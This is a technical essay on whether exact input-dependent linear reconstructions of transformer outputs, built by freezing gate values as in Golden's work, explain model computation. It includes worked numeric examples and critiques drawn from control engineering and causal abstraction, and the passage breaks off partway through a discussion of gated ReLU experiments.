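# Whether exact input-dependent linear reconstructions explain transformer computation

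## How a transformer's output can be rewritten as an exact linear map of its input

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current large language models, predicts the next word of a text. The prediction depends on the text in a strongly nonlinear way, so no single matrix could replace the network for every text. For any one text, though, a set of matrices can replace it, one for each word or word piece. Multiplying each matrix by the vector that encodes its word or word piece and adding the results reproduces the network's output to within rounding error. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, disagree about whether such matrices explain anything about the computation.

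Almost every nonlinear operation in a modern transformer is a product of two factors that both depend on the input. One factor, the *gate*, scales or weights the other, the *live factor*. If every gate is held at the value it took for a given text, only the live factors still vary, and the whole network becomes a linear function of its input. The resulting matrices are the *frozen map* for that text.

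### The parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector, called its embedding, and the network receives the text as a sequence of these vectors. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model whose weights Meta has released, each embedding has 3,072 entries.

From there on, the network keeps one running vector per token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer computes on a linear projection of the stream and adds a linear projection of the result back in. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the last position into a score for each possible next token.

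Two kinds of block process the stream between the input and the output. An attention head moves information from one position to another. It multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a match score. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving positive weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

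The other kind of block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies an activation function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The classic activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Recent language models use smoother functions such as Swish, defined as x · sigmoid(βx). The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and β is usually 1. Many models also multiply the activated signal, entry by entry, by a second linear projection of the same input, an arrangement called SwiGLU.

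Finally, a normalization step precedes each block. The usual kind, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries to keep its overall size constant, then multiplies each entry by a learned number.

The matrix products and additions in a transformer are already linear. The nonlinear operations are the softmax, the activation function, the product of two branches in SwiGLU, and the division in RMSNorm.

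### Why the ordinary derivative does not do the job

The Jacobian of a function with many inputs and outputs is the matrix of its partial derivatives. The entry in row i, column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. For a linear function f(x) = Mx, the Jacobian is M, so multiplying it by x returns the output. A first attempt at finding such a matrix for a transformer is to compute its Jacobian at the given text.

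For most functions, the Jacobian times the input does not equal the output. The derivative of x² is 2x, for example, and 2x times x is twice the right answer. The two are equal only when the function is homogeneous of order 1, meaning that f(αx) = αf(x) for every positive α. RMSNorm does not meet this condition, because doubling the vector also doubles the root mean square it is divided by, which leaves the output unchanged. The derivative in the direction of the input is therefore zero, so the *ordinary Jacobian* of RMSNorm times its input is a vector of zeros (ignoring the tiny constant that implementations add to prevent division by zero).

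### The freezing step

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, October 2025), writes every nonlinear operation in the form A(x)·x, where A(x) is a linear transform whose entries depend on the input. He then fixes A at its value for one particular input, c, and treats only the x it multiplies as a variable.

RMSNorm is the easiest case. It computes x / rms(x), and the frozen version replaces this with x / rms(c), where c is the current value of x held constant, so the denominator is a fixed number. For the vector (3, 4), the root mean square is √12.5, or about 3.536. The frozen operation multiplies each entry by 1/3.536 = 0.283 and returns (0.849, 1.131), exactly as RMSNorm does. The learned multipliers that follow are already constants, so they don't need to be frozen.

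For Swish, the gate is the sigmoid. With β = 1, the frozen version is x · sigmoid(c), a straight line through the origin. At c = 2, the slope of this line is sigmoid(2) = 0.881, so an input of 2 gives 2 × 0.881 = 1.762, the same output as Swish. The true derivative of Swish at 2 is 1.091, which is larger because increasing x also increases the gate. Multiplying this derivative by the input gives 2.182, almost a quarter more than the real output. GELU, the smooth activation that Golden lists for Google's Gemma 3, can be frozen in the same way. It is x/2 times a bracket containing a hyperbolic tangent, and the bracket is the gate.

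SwiGLU has two linear projections, W and Z, and computes Swish(Wx) ⊗ (Zx), where ⊗ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Golden's *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), the May preprint of the same work, gives the explicit method. It fixes the entire Swish branch at Swish(Wc) and lets Zx vary with x. The fixed gate therefore includes the whole output of Swish, not just the sigmoid inside it. The resulting operation is the matrix Z with each row multiplied by the corresponding entry of Swish(Wc).

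In attention, the gates are the softmax weights. Queries and keys serve only to produce these weights, so once the weights are fixed, the output depends only on the values, which are a linear function of the residual stream. If a position places weight 0.9 on token 0 and 0.1 on token 1, the head's output is 0.9·V·x₀ + 0.1·V·x₁, where V is the value matrix. The frozen map then consists of two matrices, 0.9V for token 0 and 0.1V for token 1.

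### From single operations to one matrix per token

Chains and sums of linear maps are linear, so the frozen pieces multiply out. The case of a one-token input shows how. Let N and N′ be the frozen normalizations before the two blocks of a layer. Attention over a single token has a weight of exactly 1, so the attention block is a fixed matrix A, the product of its value and output matrices. Write G for the diagonal matrix of frozen Swish values and D for the MLP's second matrix. Since each block adds its result to the stream, one full layer turns the input c into

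(I + D·G·Z·N′)(I + A·N)·c

where I is the identity matrix, standing for the part of the stream that passes through untouched. A model with 28 layers, such as Llama 3.2 3B, is a product of 28 pairs of brackets like these with a last normalization at the end. Everything to the left of c multiplies out to a single matrix.

With several tokens, attention carries contributions across positions, and each token can reach the last position by many routes. Collecting all the routes that start at token i gives a matrix Jᵢ, and the output is

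y = J₀(c)·c₀ + J₁(c)·c₁ + … + Jₖ(c)·cₖ

Each matrix multiplies only its own token's embedding, but its entries depend on the whole sequence because every token helps determine the gate values. Golden shows this with Llama 3.2 3B, which generates text starting from only the token that marks the beginning of a document. That token's matrix changes each time another token is added. The output y, which Golden calls the predicted output embedding, is the vector just before the unembedding.

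An additive constant (a bias) on the live path would leave a remainder that no matrix acting on the input could reproduce. Golden therefore restricts the method to models whose linear layers have no biases, which include many open-weight language models. This restriction is mild because a bias can always be written as a weight on an extra input dimension that equals one, as Elhage and colleagues point out for transformers generally.

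Software can compute the product of these matrices automatically. Deep-learning libraries calculate derivatives by recording each step of a computation, and PyTorch's detach() command marks a quantity as a constant for that calculation. Golden applies detach() at every gate. The forward pass, and so the model's prediction, stays exactly the same, but the Jacobian that PyTorch computes is now the frozen map, which Golden calls the "detached Jacobian".

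### What Golden measured

Golden ran the procedure on models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B. An appendix covers Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a Qwen 3 8B model distilled from DeepSeek R1. These models are all small compared with frontier systems, but the algebra does not depend on model size. The running example is the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", Qwen 3 14B with "only" and Gemma 3 4B with "Golden".

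In double precision, the reconstruction differs from the true output by a relative error below 10⁻¹³, measured as the length of the error vector divided by the length of the output vector. Golden gives a typical figure nearer 10⁻¹⁴. Double-precision numbers have a relative spacing of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the error is roughly tens to hundreds of times that spacing, about what one would expect after dozens of layers of arithmetic. *Exact reconstruction* here means that rounding is the only error left. Since the algebra guarantees the match, the measurement mainly confirms that the detach commands are in the right places and that no stray bias or overlooked nonlinearity remains.

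As a baseline, Golden also multiplied the ordinary Jacobian by the same input. In a scatter plot of true output entries against reconstructed ones, the frozen map's points lie on the diagonal, while the ordinary Jacobian's points for Qwen 3 14B are far from it. The ordinary Jacobian fails because, as the small examples above show, every Swish adds an error like the gap between 1.762 and 2.182, every normalization removes the component along its input, and attention adds terms for how its weights would change.

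The frozen map holds for only one input, so it must be recomputed for each new one. Computing the full set of matrices for an eight-token prompt takes around 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B in double precision on a 40-gigabyte card. An approximate method finds only the leading singular vectors, which are the input and output directions that a matrix connects most strongly. It works on longer texts, up to about 100 tokens when finding the top 16 vectors and a little over 400 when finding only the first.

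### Pointwise and piecewise linearity

The preprint and the published paper describe the same construction in different words. In May 2025, Golden called the models "locally linear" and the reconstruction "nearly exact", with relative errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. The October version uses "pointwise linear" and "equivalent" instead, and gives the relative error in double precision.

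Rounding explains both the change in the numbers and the "nearly" in the preprint. If the approximation had a mathematical error, finer arithmetic would at some point stop improving the result. Instead, the error falls roughly in line with the precision of the number format, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻¹³ (the preprint compares standard deviations instead of vector lengths, which makes little difference at this scale). The preprint also included a larger model, a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. In double precision its weights alone would fill 560 gigabytes, which may be why the published headline claim covers models only up to 14 billion parameters.

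"Locally linear" suggests a map that is accurate in some neighbourhood of the input. A *piecewise linear* function, such as a ReLU network, is one example. ReLU's gate is either 0 or 1. It is 1 at x = 2 and still 1 at x = 2.1, so the matrix found at one input is also correct for every nearby input with the same pattern of zeros and ones. These patterns divide the input space into regions, and within each region the network is a single linear map, or a linear map plus a constant if it has biases.

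A Swish gate changes continuously with its input instead of staying constant over a range. It is 0.881 at x = 2 and 0.891 at x = 2.1, so the slope frozen at the first point is wrong at the second. Softmax weights and normalization factors also change continuously. A network built from these parts is *pointwise linear*, meaning that a matrix matches its output at each input, but the matrix differs between nearby inputs.

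"Locally linear" also commonly means that a function has a tangent, but the frozen map is not that tangent either. At x = 2, the tangent to Swish has slope 1.091, while the frozen line has slope 0.881 and crosses the curve. In a ReLU network without biases, the frozen map and the ordinary Jacobian are the same matrix, so that matrix both reconstructs the output exactly and describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. In a transformer, the two matrices differ. The preprint already stated that its map was valid only at the input where it was computed, so the published wording corrects the label without changing the finding.

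### Where the method comes from

The idea predates current language models. *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (Golden, Sandler and York, 2025) traces it to a 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues on what they called the extended data Jacobian matrix. That paper studied simple ReLU networks, where ordinary differentiation is enough to obtain the linear map.

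Golden's method is modeled directly on a study of image denoising, *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019). In it, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues investigated why networks trained to denoise images at one range of noise levels failed badly outside that range. They wrote a ReLU network's output for a noisy image y as A_y·y + b_y, a matrix times the image plus a leftover constant, and found that the constant grew sharply at unfamiliar noise levels. Removing every additive constant from the architecture fixed the failure. It also reduced the output to f(y) = A_y·y, where A_y is the Jacobian at y, so that multiplying the input by a positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor.

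Each row of the matrix lists the weights with which the network averages noisy pixels to produce one clean pixel. Mohan and colleagues found that these weights spread over uniform areas, stop at edges, and cover a wider area as the noise increases, much as in hand-designed filters. Most of the matrix's singular values were close to zero, so the network was in effect projecting the image onto a small set of directions that carried its visible features. Golden applies the same tools to language models. For normalization, he also borrows a technique from the denoising code, whose batch-normalization layer treats its variance as a constant when computing derivatives.

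Elhage and colleagues offered a precedent for transformers in a thought experiment. They imagined running a model twice, recording the attention weights on the first run and forcing the model to reuse them on the second. The scores for the next token are then a linear function of the input tokens. They applied this to small attention-only models and set aside layer normalization, which they said could mostly be folded into the neighbouring weights. They did not extend the method to MLP blocks because, they wrote, the GELU activation prevents one from linearizing through an MLP as one can through attention. Golden freezes the activation's multiplier too, which extends the method to complete transformers.

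A separate line of work, which Golden does not cite, had reached most of the same recipe by 2022. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) wanted attributions, which divide a model's output among the inputs that produced it. A popular method multiplies each input value by the derivative of the output with respect to that value. A natural requirement, called conservation, is that the resulting scores add up to the output. For a single output number, conservation is the same as exact reconstruction.

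Ali and colleagues proved that gradient times input violates conservation in two places in a transformer. In attention, an extra term appears whenever the match scores covary with the token vectors, which they nearly always do because they are computed from those vectors. In LayerNorm, which resembles RMSNorm but also subtracts the mean, the total score is multiplied by 1 − Var/(ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁵, only about 1/100,000 of the score remains. To fix both problems, they froze the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominator with detach(), then took gradient times input as before. They did not change the other layers, including the activation functions, so in a model with GELU the sum would still be off by whatever the activations contribute. Freezing the activation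 functions as well, and keeping whole matrices instead of one score per input, gives Golden's map.

The matrices are practical to compute, exist for any transformer with a suitable architecture, and reproduce its output to within numerical precision. For an eight-token prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, there are eight matrices, each 3,072 by 3,072, with about 75 million numbers in total, and each new prompt needs its own set. Golden and colleagues describe this as trading an extremely difficult mathematical problem for a challenging data problem. Golden has begun to work on the data problem by reading the singular vectors as words and using the matrices to steer other texts. But the matrices are built by fixing every gate at a value the model has already computed, so it remains unclear what they reveal about the computation.

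## Why exactness alone proves little

Golden counts exactness among the strengths of his method, which he says gives "a more exact representation for interpretation than other methods". He is comparing it with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features, usually with some error. A short argument suggests that the frozen map's exactness is no evidence about the model at all:

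1. Every function equals an input-dependent matrix times its input.
2. A property that every function has gives no information about any particular function.
3. So exact reconstruction is not evidence about how a transformer works.

The first premise is a mathematical claim with a one-line proof. The second is the ordinary rule of evidence that a test result supports a hypothesis only if that result would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct badly, so a low error is informative about it, but the frozen map's error is at rounding level whatever the model has learned.

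### A matrix for every function

Let f be any function that turns vectors into vectors, and let x be any input other than zero. Define

A(x) = f(x)xᵀ / ‖x‖²

where xᵀ is x laid out as a row and ‖x‖² is the sum of its squared entries. A column times a row is a matrix, so A(x) is a matrix. Multiplying it by x gives f(x)(xᵀx)/‖x‖², and since xᵀx is the same number as ‖x‖², the result is f(x).

Suppose the input is (3, 4) and the output is (1, 2). Then ‖x‖² is 25, and the rows of A are (0.12, 0.16) and (0.24, 0.32). The first row gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the second gives 0.72 + 1.28 = 2. The same construction works whether the outputs came from a neural network or a table of random numbers, and f does not have to be continuous. The only exception is an input of zero, which every matrix sends to zero.

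The construction also works for a prompt of several tokens. Joining the embeddings end to end makes one long vector, and the matrix then splits into one block per token:

Jᵢ = y·cᵢᵀ / (‖c₀‖² + … + ‖cₖ‖²)

This construction has the same format as Golden's frozen map, with one matrix per token and contributions that sum exactly to the output y. Each token's contribution is y multiplied by that token's share of the embeddings' total squared length. Tokens with longer embeddings therefore get more credit, regardless of how the model used them.

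This trivial matrix is also a useful baseline for other findings. Golden decodes the singular vectors of the frozen map into words by matching the input-side vectors to the nearest token embeddings and passing the output-side vectors through the unembedding. For the prompt about the bridge out of Marin, the input side yields variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some unrelated words, and the output side yields candidates such as "most" and "first". The trivial matrix for the token "bridge" has a single pair of singular vectors, one along the embedding of "bridge" and the other along the model's output, so they would decode to "bridge" and the predicted word. Finding the prompt and the prediction in the leading singular vectors is therefore not evidence that a matrix has captured the computation.

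The same caution applies to rank. Golden measures the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. A value of 1 means that the matrix has only one pair of singular vectors, one for the input and one for the output. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token has an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Golden concludes that a few singular vectors can approximate the entire forward computation. But one pair is enough to reproduce any function exactly at a single input. The low rank is still a finding about frozen maps, since the freezing method doesn't force it, but it doesn't show that the model's computation is simple. The second and third singular vectors are more promising. In the later layers of Qwen 3 14B, they decode to words such as "coast", "highway" and "exit", and a rank-one matrix would have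 no second or third pair to decode.

### Many exact matrices for one output

Exactness also does not determine a unique matrix. If N(x) is any matrix for which N(x)x = 0, then A(x) + N(x) gives the same output for x as A(x). A great many such matrices exist. For an eight-token prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, the map has about 75 million entries, and exactness imposes only 3,072 equations on them, one for each row of 24,576 entries.

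Some of the alternatives arise naturally. *Learning Control-Oriented Dynamical Structure from Data* (Richards, Slotine and colleagues, 2023) proves that the ordinary Jacobian, averaged along a path between two points, gives the exact difference between the function's values at those points. On the straight line from zero to x, the point is sx, with s running from 0 to 1, and f(sx) changes at the rate J(sx)x, where J is the ordinary Jacobian. Adding up these changes gives f(x) − f(0), so if f(0) = 0, the averaged Jacobian times x is exactly f(x). A curved path generally gives a different average, which is just as exact. Integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method, takes its scores from the straight-line average.

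A matrix of this kind can reproduce the output at x while mostly describing how the function behaves elsewhere. In RMSNorm, for example, if x has a root mean square of 1 and the stabilizing constant under the square root is 10⁻⁵, the output reaches about 95% of its final size within the first 1% of the path from zero to x. Nearly all of the average therefore comes from inputs close to zero, which the model never receives.

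Two exact matrices for the same SwiGLU unit can attribute its output to different inputs. Suppose the input has two coordinates, 2 and 3. The unit applies Swish to the first and multiplies the result by the second, so the output is Swish(2) × 3 = 1.762 × 3 = 5.285. Holding the Swish branch constant, as Golden does, gives the row (0, 1.762). Multiplying this row by the input returns 5.285, all of it from the second coordinate. But Swish(2) is itself a product, 2 × sigmoid(2), so we can instead hold the sigmoid and the second coordinate constant. The first coordinate is then multiplied by 0.881 × 3 = 2.642, which gives the row (2.642, 0). This row also returns 5.285, but all of it comes from the first coordinate.

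| How one obtains the row | Row | From first coordinate | From second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the Swish branch | (0, 1.762) | 0 | 5.285 |
| Freeze the sigmoid and the second coordinate | (2.642, 0) | 5.285 | 0 |
| Average these two rows | (1.321, 0.881) | 2.642 | 2.642 |
| Average the ordinary Jacobian from zero to the input | (1.471, 0.781) | 2.941 | 2.344 |
| Apply f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² | (0.813, 1.220) | 1.626 | 3.659 |

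All five rows are exact apart from rounding in the last digit, but which coordinate appears to matter more depends on the row.

Golden gives little reason for preferring the first row. He argues that each of these activation functions contains a linear x term, which can vary while the nonlinear terms are held fixed. But SwiGLU contains two such terms, one in each branch, and he freezes the one that he lets vary in plain Swish.

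Attention allows a similar choice of what to hold fixed. If we freeze the attention weights, the output comes from the tokens that the head attends to. But each weight p depends on a query-key match score s and can be written as (p/s) × s. If no score is zero, we can instead freeze p/s, the keys and the values, and let only the query vary. The result is again linear and exact, and the whole output now comes from the token at the attending position. This would be an odd way to describe attention, but exactness doesn't rule it out.

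### The same factorization in control engineering

Control engineers have used this factorization for decades in aircraft, satellites and robots. Linear systems have a well-understood optimal controller, the linear quadratic regulator, but most real systems are not linear. Engineers therefore write the dynamics as f(x) = A(x)x, where x is the current state (such as positions and speeds), and freeze A at that state. They compute the control as if the system were linear, apply it briefly, and repeat at the next state. They call this extended linearization, or putting the system into state-dependent coefficient form. According to *Numerical Solutions for Stochastic Continuous-time Algebraic Riccati Equations* (2024), the idea is to "simply hide nonlinearity" by letting the coefficient matrices depend on the state.

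*State-Dependent Riccati Equation (SDRE) Control*, a 2008 survey by Çimen, gives the standard results and traces the method back to 1962. If f is continuously differentiable and f(0) = 0, there is always a continuous matrix A(x) such that f(x) = A(x)x. The one-line construction above needs neither condition away from zero, but its matrix can jump as x passes through zero. When x is a single number, the multiplier has to be f(x)/x, so the sigmoid is the only possible gate for Swish in that case. Çimen takes this single-number result from a 1996 paper by Cloutier, D'Souza and Mracek.

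With two or more coordinates, the multiplier is no longer unique. A nonlinear term f can be written as a coefficient of f/x₁ on the first coordinate or f/x₂ on the second. For the SwiGLU unit, these are 5.285/2 = 2.642 and 5.285/3 = 1.762, the two rows found above. Çimen adds that αA₁ + (1 − α)A₂ is exact for any number α, including those outside the range 0 to 1, so two factorizations give infinitely many more. For example, doubling the first row in the table and subtracting the second gives (−2.642, 3.523), which is also exact. In this row, the first coordinate contributes −5.285 to the output.

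Control engineers treat this freedom as a design choice. Çimen notes that an arbitrary factorization does not generally lead to the optimal controller. The choice of factorization can also change whether the frozen system appears controllable, meaning that the control input can steer every coordinate. The real system may differ from the frozen one in whether it is controllable.

For example, suppose x₁ changes at the rate x₁·x₂ and a control acts only on x₂. We can write this rate as a matrix entry, frozen at its current value, times a live variable. If x₂ is frozen and x₁ is live, the matrix has no route from x₂ to x₁, so the standard linear test finds that the control can't affect x₁. If x₁ is frozen and x₂ is live, the matrix has that route. In the real system, changing x₂ does change how fast x₁ grows, unless x₁ is zero. Both matrices give the current rate of change exactly, but the first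 is misleading about what the control can do.

Exactness doesn't guarantee a better controller either. The usual alternative approximates the system as linear, using its Jacobian at the target state. Richards and colleagues report that controllers built on the exact factorization often work over a wide range of states, but these controllers are guaranteed to stabilize the system only near the target and may not outperform the approximate method. The team therefore learned factorizations from data and tested how well the resulting controllers followed a planned path in simulation, which a factorization could fail to do well even if it was exact.

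### Descriptions that fit any network

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) ran into the same problem when they tried to build interpretable networks in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They began with a linear model, in which each input feature has a fixed coefficient, and let the coefficients depend on the input, giving f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx. If a deep network computes θ and nothing constrains it, they wrote, the model is "surely no more interpretable than" any other deep network. They therefore trained their models to keep θ(x) nearly constant around each input, so that the coefficients approximately matched the function's gradient. A frozen map's coefficients need not match the gradient; for Swish, for example, the frozen slope differs from it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) similarly warns that unconstrained coefficients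 can depend on interactions between features and produce unstable interpretations.

A more elaborate version of the problem arises in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher chooses an alignment map, a function that translates the network's hidden activations into the algorithm's variables. The researcher then replaces the part of an activation that stands for one variable with the corresponding part from a different input's activation. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these trials in which the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

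Most researchers have used linear alignment maps, although causal abstraction doesn't require them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, any algorithm can be matched to any network under five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network needs enough neurons, suitably ordered, to hold the algorithm's variables. It must also solve the task.

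Their experiments dropped the last assumption. In one task, the model had to predict the next word of a short story. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm had one inner variable, the order in which the names appeared. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear alignment maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. With the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, so their accuracy, unlike that of the nonlinear maps, distinguished a trained model from an untrained one.

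A perfect match is uninformative for both alignment maps and frozen maps, because each class of descriptions is large enough to contain a match for almost anything. But an alignment map has to work across many inputs, including held-out ones, while a frozen map uses a new matrix for each input, and that matrix has to match only one output. In this respect exact reconstruction is the easier test to pass, and the proof that every function passes it requires none of the five assumptions.

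Golden's method is much less flexible in another respect. Sutter and colleagues fit their maps to data by gradient descent, and they describe the perfect map in their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting that might not be learnable from limited data. Golden does no fitting, because once he has chosen which factors stay live, the weights and the prompt determine every entry of the frozen map.

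### What the model's own weights add

A defender of the frozen map can build on this difference. The frozen map is a product of the model's own weight matrices and the gate values the model computed. Golden also reports that the method reproduces the output of every layer, and of the attention and MLP blocks within each layer. A single matrix of the form f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² maps the embeddings directly to the final output, so it reproduces none of these intermediate outputs.

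Matching every intermediate output doesn't distinguish the frozen map from the trivial one, because a critic can apply the trivial construction at each layer. If one layer turns h₀ into h₁ and the next turns h₁ into h₂, the matrices h₁h₀ᵀ/‖h₀‖² and h₂h₁ᵀ/‖h₁‖² reproduce both outputs exactly. Their product is h₂h₀ᵀ/‖h₀‖², which is also what the trivial construction gives when applied directly to h₀ and h₂.

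The frozen map records multiplications that the model performed, whereas the trivial matrix only restates the result. In the SwiGLU example, the network computes 1.762 on its way to the output and then multiplies the second coordinate by it. It never computes 0.813 or 1.220, the entries that the trivial formula gives.

This reply defeats the argument's first premise only for a narrower property than exactness, which is having an exact matrix composed of the function's own weights and gate values. Every function has some exact matrix, but a table of random numbers has no weights from which to compose one. Transformers do have such a matrix, and this is a fact about transformers in particular. It took work to establish because Elhage and colleagues had thought the activation function prevented it.

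The algebra works for any values of the weights, so every bias-free transformer of this design, even an untrained one, has a matrix that exactly reconstructs its output for a given input. The existence of this matrix is therefore evidence about the architecture, but not about what a particular model has learned. Any evidence about that has to come from the numbers in the matrix.

Those numbers depend on which factor is left unfrozen, and appealing to the model's own weights doesn't settle which one it should be. The row (2.642, 0) comes from 0.881 and 3, both of which the model computed, and the row (0, 1.762) also comes from values the model computed. Either choice, applied throughout the network, gives a frozen map that is exact at every layer.

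A better argument for Golden's choice comes from changing the input and checking which row still gives the right output. If the second coordinate rises from 3 to 4, the output rises to 7.046, exactly as (0, 1.762) predicts. If the first coordinate rises from 2 to 3, the output rises to 8.573, but the row (2.642, 0) predicts only 7.927 because the sigmoid has risen too. Golden's row therefore correctly predicts the effect of changing one coordinate, while the alternative predicts neither effect correctly. This advantage depends on the curve of the Swish function. Some networks leave Swish out and just multiply the two branches, and there each row correctly predicts the effect of changing its own coordinate, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. Even in SwiGLU, Golden's row predicts no change when the first coordinate moves, although that coordinate alone determines the multiplier of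 1.762.

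## What the frozen gates decide

Golden's row for the SwiGLU unit leaves out how the first coordinate sets the gate, and the frozen map has the same gap throughout a transformer. The map describes what the model did once the gates were set, but not how the input set them. A critic can therefore say that freezing only moves the nonlinear part of the computation into the gate values without explaining it.

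This relocation objection is separate from the argument that every function has an exact matrix. It grants that the frozen map consists of the model's own weights and gate values, and asks what the map omits. Write the output for an input x as M(x)x, where M(x) is the frozen map at x. For a second input x′, the change in output is

M(x′)x′ − M(x)x = M(x)(x′ − x) + [M(x′) − M(x)]x′

When the input changes from x to x′, the frozen map at x predicts that the output changes by M(x)(x′ − x). The rest of the change comes from gates that take different values at x′. If that remainder is large, the frozen map at x explains little about why the model treats the two inputs differently.

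### A lookup by attention

Suppose a prompt lists Ann's bank balance as 10 and Ben's as −10, followed by a question about one of them. An attention head could retrieve the balance by matching the name, with the balances as values, keys of (1, 0) for Ann and (0, 1) for Ben, and a query computed from the name in the question. A question about Ann produces the query (4, 0), whose dot products with the two keys are 4 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights of e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) = 0.982 and 1/(e⁴ + 1) = 0.018. The output is 0.982 × 10 + 0.018 × (−10) = 9.64.

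If the question is about Ben instead, the query becomes (0, 4) and the scores swap, so the true output is −9.64. The frozen map from the first question still returns 9.64 because neither balance has changed and its coefficient for the query is zero, even though the query determines the answer. Its other coefficients are 0.982 for Ann's balance and 0.018 for Ben's. In the formula above, the frozen map predicts a change of 0, and the gates account for the whole change of −19.28.

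The ordinary Jacobian does somewhat better, because it includes the effect of the scores on the weights. Its entries for the two scores are 0.353 and −0.353, so lowering the first score by 4 and raising the second by 4 should reduce the output by 2.83, to 6.81. The predicted change has the right sign, but 6.81 is still far from the actual output of −9.64, because the softmax is nearly flat when one score is much larger than the other.

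The frozen map correctly predicts how the output changes when the stored values change. If Ann's balance rises to 12 and the keys stay the same, the output rises to 11.60. The map also shows that the answer came mostly from Ann's entry, which has a coefficient of 0.982. It doesn't show that the entry got this weight because of the name in the question. In a complete model, even the weight is hard to see, because each token's matrix combines the gates of every layer.

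The name in the question would also rarely have a coefficient of exactly zero in a complete model, because its vector travels along the residual stream and other heads can copy from it. The frozen map includes these contributions, but their size doesn't indicate how much the lookup depended on the name.

Freezing leaves out less for other heads. If a head always puts all its weight on the previous token, its attention weights are the same for every text, so its frozen map is also correct for every text, normalization aside. The relocation objection is more serious when the gates vary a lot and much of the answer depends on that variation.

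### Where a head looks and what it copies

The lookup head has two separate jobs: choosing an entry and copying its value. Elhage and colleagues show that the weights of every attention head divide along the same line. Leaving out normalization, the head's output at position i is

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, and W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. The attention weights Aᵢⱼ come from applying the softmax to the scores xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ, where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. The query and key matrices determine where the head looks, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues call these pairs the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

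Freezing keeps the OV circuit intact and reduces the QK circuit to the numbers Aᵢⱼ. In a SwiGLU block, the matrix W inside the Swish branch likewise contributes only the gate values. A layer with a SwiGLU block has seven large weight matrices, four in attention and three in the MLP. Three of the seven (the query matrix, the key matrix and W) affect the frozen map only through the gates.

Elhage and colleagues explained both circuits in small models. For a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, they multiplied each circuit into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives one token's attention score for another. The OV table shows how attending to a token changes the score of each possible next token. Together, the tables describe patterns of the form "A … B C", in which the current token B attends to an earlier A, making C more likely to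 come next.

These tables come directly from the weights, so they apply to every text, and the QK table supplies the part of the computation that freezing omits. In deeper models, earlier layers change the vectors that produce the queries and keys, so the identities of two tokens no longer determine their attention score, and explaining the score requires further methods.

### Retraining the weights under fixed gates

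The bank-balance example shows that gates can determine an answer, but not how often they do so in trained networks. The most direct experiments on this question used image classifiers from before 2025, most of them built with ReLU, whose gates are either 0 or 1. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) first divides a ReLU network into paths, each running from one input entry to the output through one unit in each hidden layer. A path contributes the input entry times all the weights along the path if every gate on it is 1, and nothing otherwise.

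The network's output is the sum of these contributions. For every path, Lakshminarayanan and Singh multiply the input entry by the gates and collect these products in a vector called the neural path feature. A second vector, the neural path value, holds the product of the weights along each path. The output is the inner product of the two vectors, which have one entry per path. One of their networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 input pixels and four hidden layers of 128 units, which makes about 210 billion paths to each output. In a ReLU network without biases, the frozen map's coefficient for a pixel is the sum of the weight products over all the active paths that start at that pixel.

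To separate the gates from the weights, Lakshminarayanan and Singh used two networks of the same shape. A gating network receives the image, and its units switch on or off as usual. A weight network has no switches of its own and multiplies each unit's signal by the gate of the matching unit in the gating network. The weight network always started from random weights and learned the task from labelled images. The gates came from one of three sources:

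- **Random gates** came from an untrained gating network that stayed fixed.
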